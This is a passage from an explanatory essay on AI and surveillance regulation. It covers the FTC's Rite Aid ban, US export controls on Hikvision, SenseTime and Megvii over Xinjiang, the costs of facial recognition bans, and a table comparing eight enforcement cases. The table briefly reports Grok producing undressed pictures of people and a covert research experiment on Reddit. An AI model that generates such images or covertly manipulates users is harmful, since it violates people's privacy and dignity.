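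Where no special statute exists, courts and regulators can sometimes apply older laws. The Kentucky judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's case proceed relied on the constitution. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used a general law against unfair business practices to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's software had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. But each such ruling applies to only one operator and comes after the harm has happened.

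### Export controls on Chinese suppliers

The United States tried to restrict supplies to the Xinjiang police, since no foreign court can order them to switch off their platform. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. They included the region's police and eight companies, among them the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. Exporters need a licence to send American goods or technology to anyone on the list, and the government can refuse it.

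By then the mass detentions had been going on for almost three years. The measure also didn't stop the companies from growing. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. Its growth nearly stopped in 2022, but China's economy was also weak that year, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek, a voice recognition company on the list, was renting access to advanced American chips it couldn't buy, and that SenseTime had obtained some through subsidiaries.

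Hikvision's revenue is an imperfect test of the export controls, because the company might have grown faster without them. The controls probably raised costs and made some foreign customers wary. But much of the Xinjiang platform seems to run on simple rules, which don't need advanced chips. The controls are better suited to keeping American companies out of the repression than to ending it, and a government that is serious about keeping its companies out should act before the cameras are installed.

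### What bans cost

A city that completely bans police facial recognition will leave some crimes unsolved, though nobody has measured how many. London's cameras, for example, have found dangerous men. The European rule for live cameras should leave fewer crimes unsolved than San Francisco's ban, because it still allows searches for kidnapped children and suspected murderers. A rule like Detroit's should leave even fewer, since police can still follow up every match.

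The complaint that bans stifle innovation is weaker. Firms that sell emotion-reading software to employers do lose customers, but the law was meant to stop those sales. Most of the Act's paperwork comes from its rules for high-risk systems rather than its bans, and legislators conceded in the 2026 amendment that the burden was heavier than expected. They relaxed some of those rules and added two bans, which shows that they could respond to businesses' complaints without allowing the worst uses.

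Exceptions can make a ban ineffective, but some are necessary. A doctor may need software that recognises pain, and an adult may consent to a fake nude of themselves. The most important thing is who decides whether an exception applies. A judge can review a police request to search a crowd for a murderer and refuse it before the search begins. But if a government decides for itself that its surveillance serves national security, the people being watched may never learn of it and so have no chance to challenge it.

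Eight of the best-documented cases compare as follows:

| Case | Did a rule exist? | Did it cover the operator? | Could anyone detect the breach? | Did a penalty follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit | Yes, the constitution's limits on arrests | Yes | Yes, after the arrest | $300,000 settlement and enforceable police rules |
| Nikolay Glukhin's arrest in Moscow | Yes, the European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, at the time | By inference, as the state confirmed nothing | A judgment, but the cameras stayed |
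| The Xinjiang platform | Yes, international human rights law | Yes, but no court could enforce it | Mainly through leaks and a copy of the app | Export restrictions |
| The Dutch childcare model | Yes, privacy and discrimination law | Yes | Yes, after years | €2.75 million fine and compensation; no prosecutions |
| Clearview's face database in the EU | Yes, the GDPR | Regulators say yes, Clearview says no | Yes, after press reports | Nearly €100 million in fines; nothing paid by April 2025 |
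| The Reddit experiment | Forum rules and research ethics; Article 5 probably didn't apply | Yes | Yes, once the researchers disclosed it | A formal warning |
| Grok's undressed pictures | Yes, privacy and online safety law | Mostly | Yes, the pictures were public | Canada found a breach; the EU and British cases remain open |
| The school in Minab | Yes, the law of war | Yes | Yes, from video and satellite pictures | None by early December 2026 |
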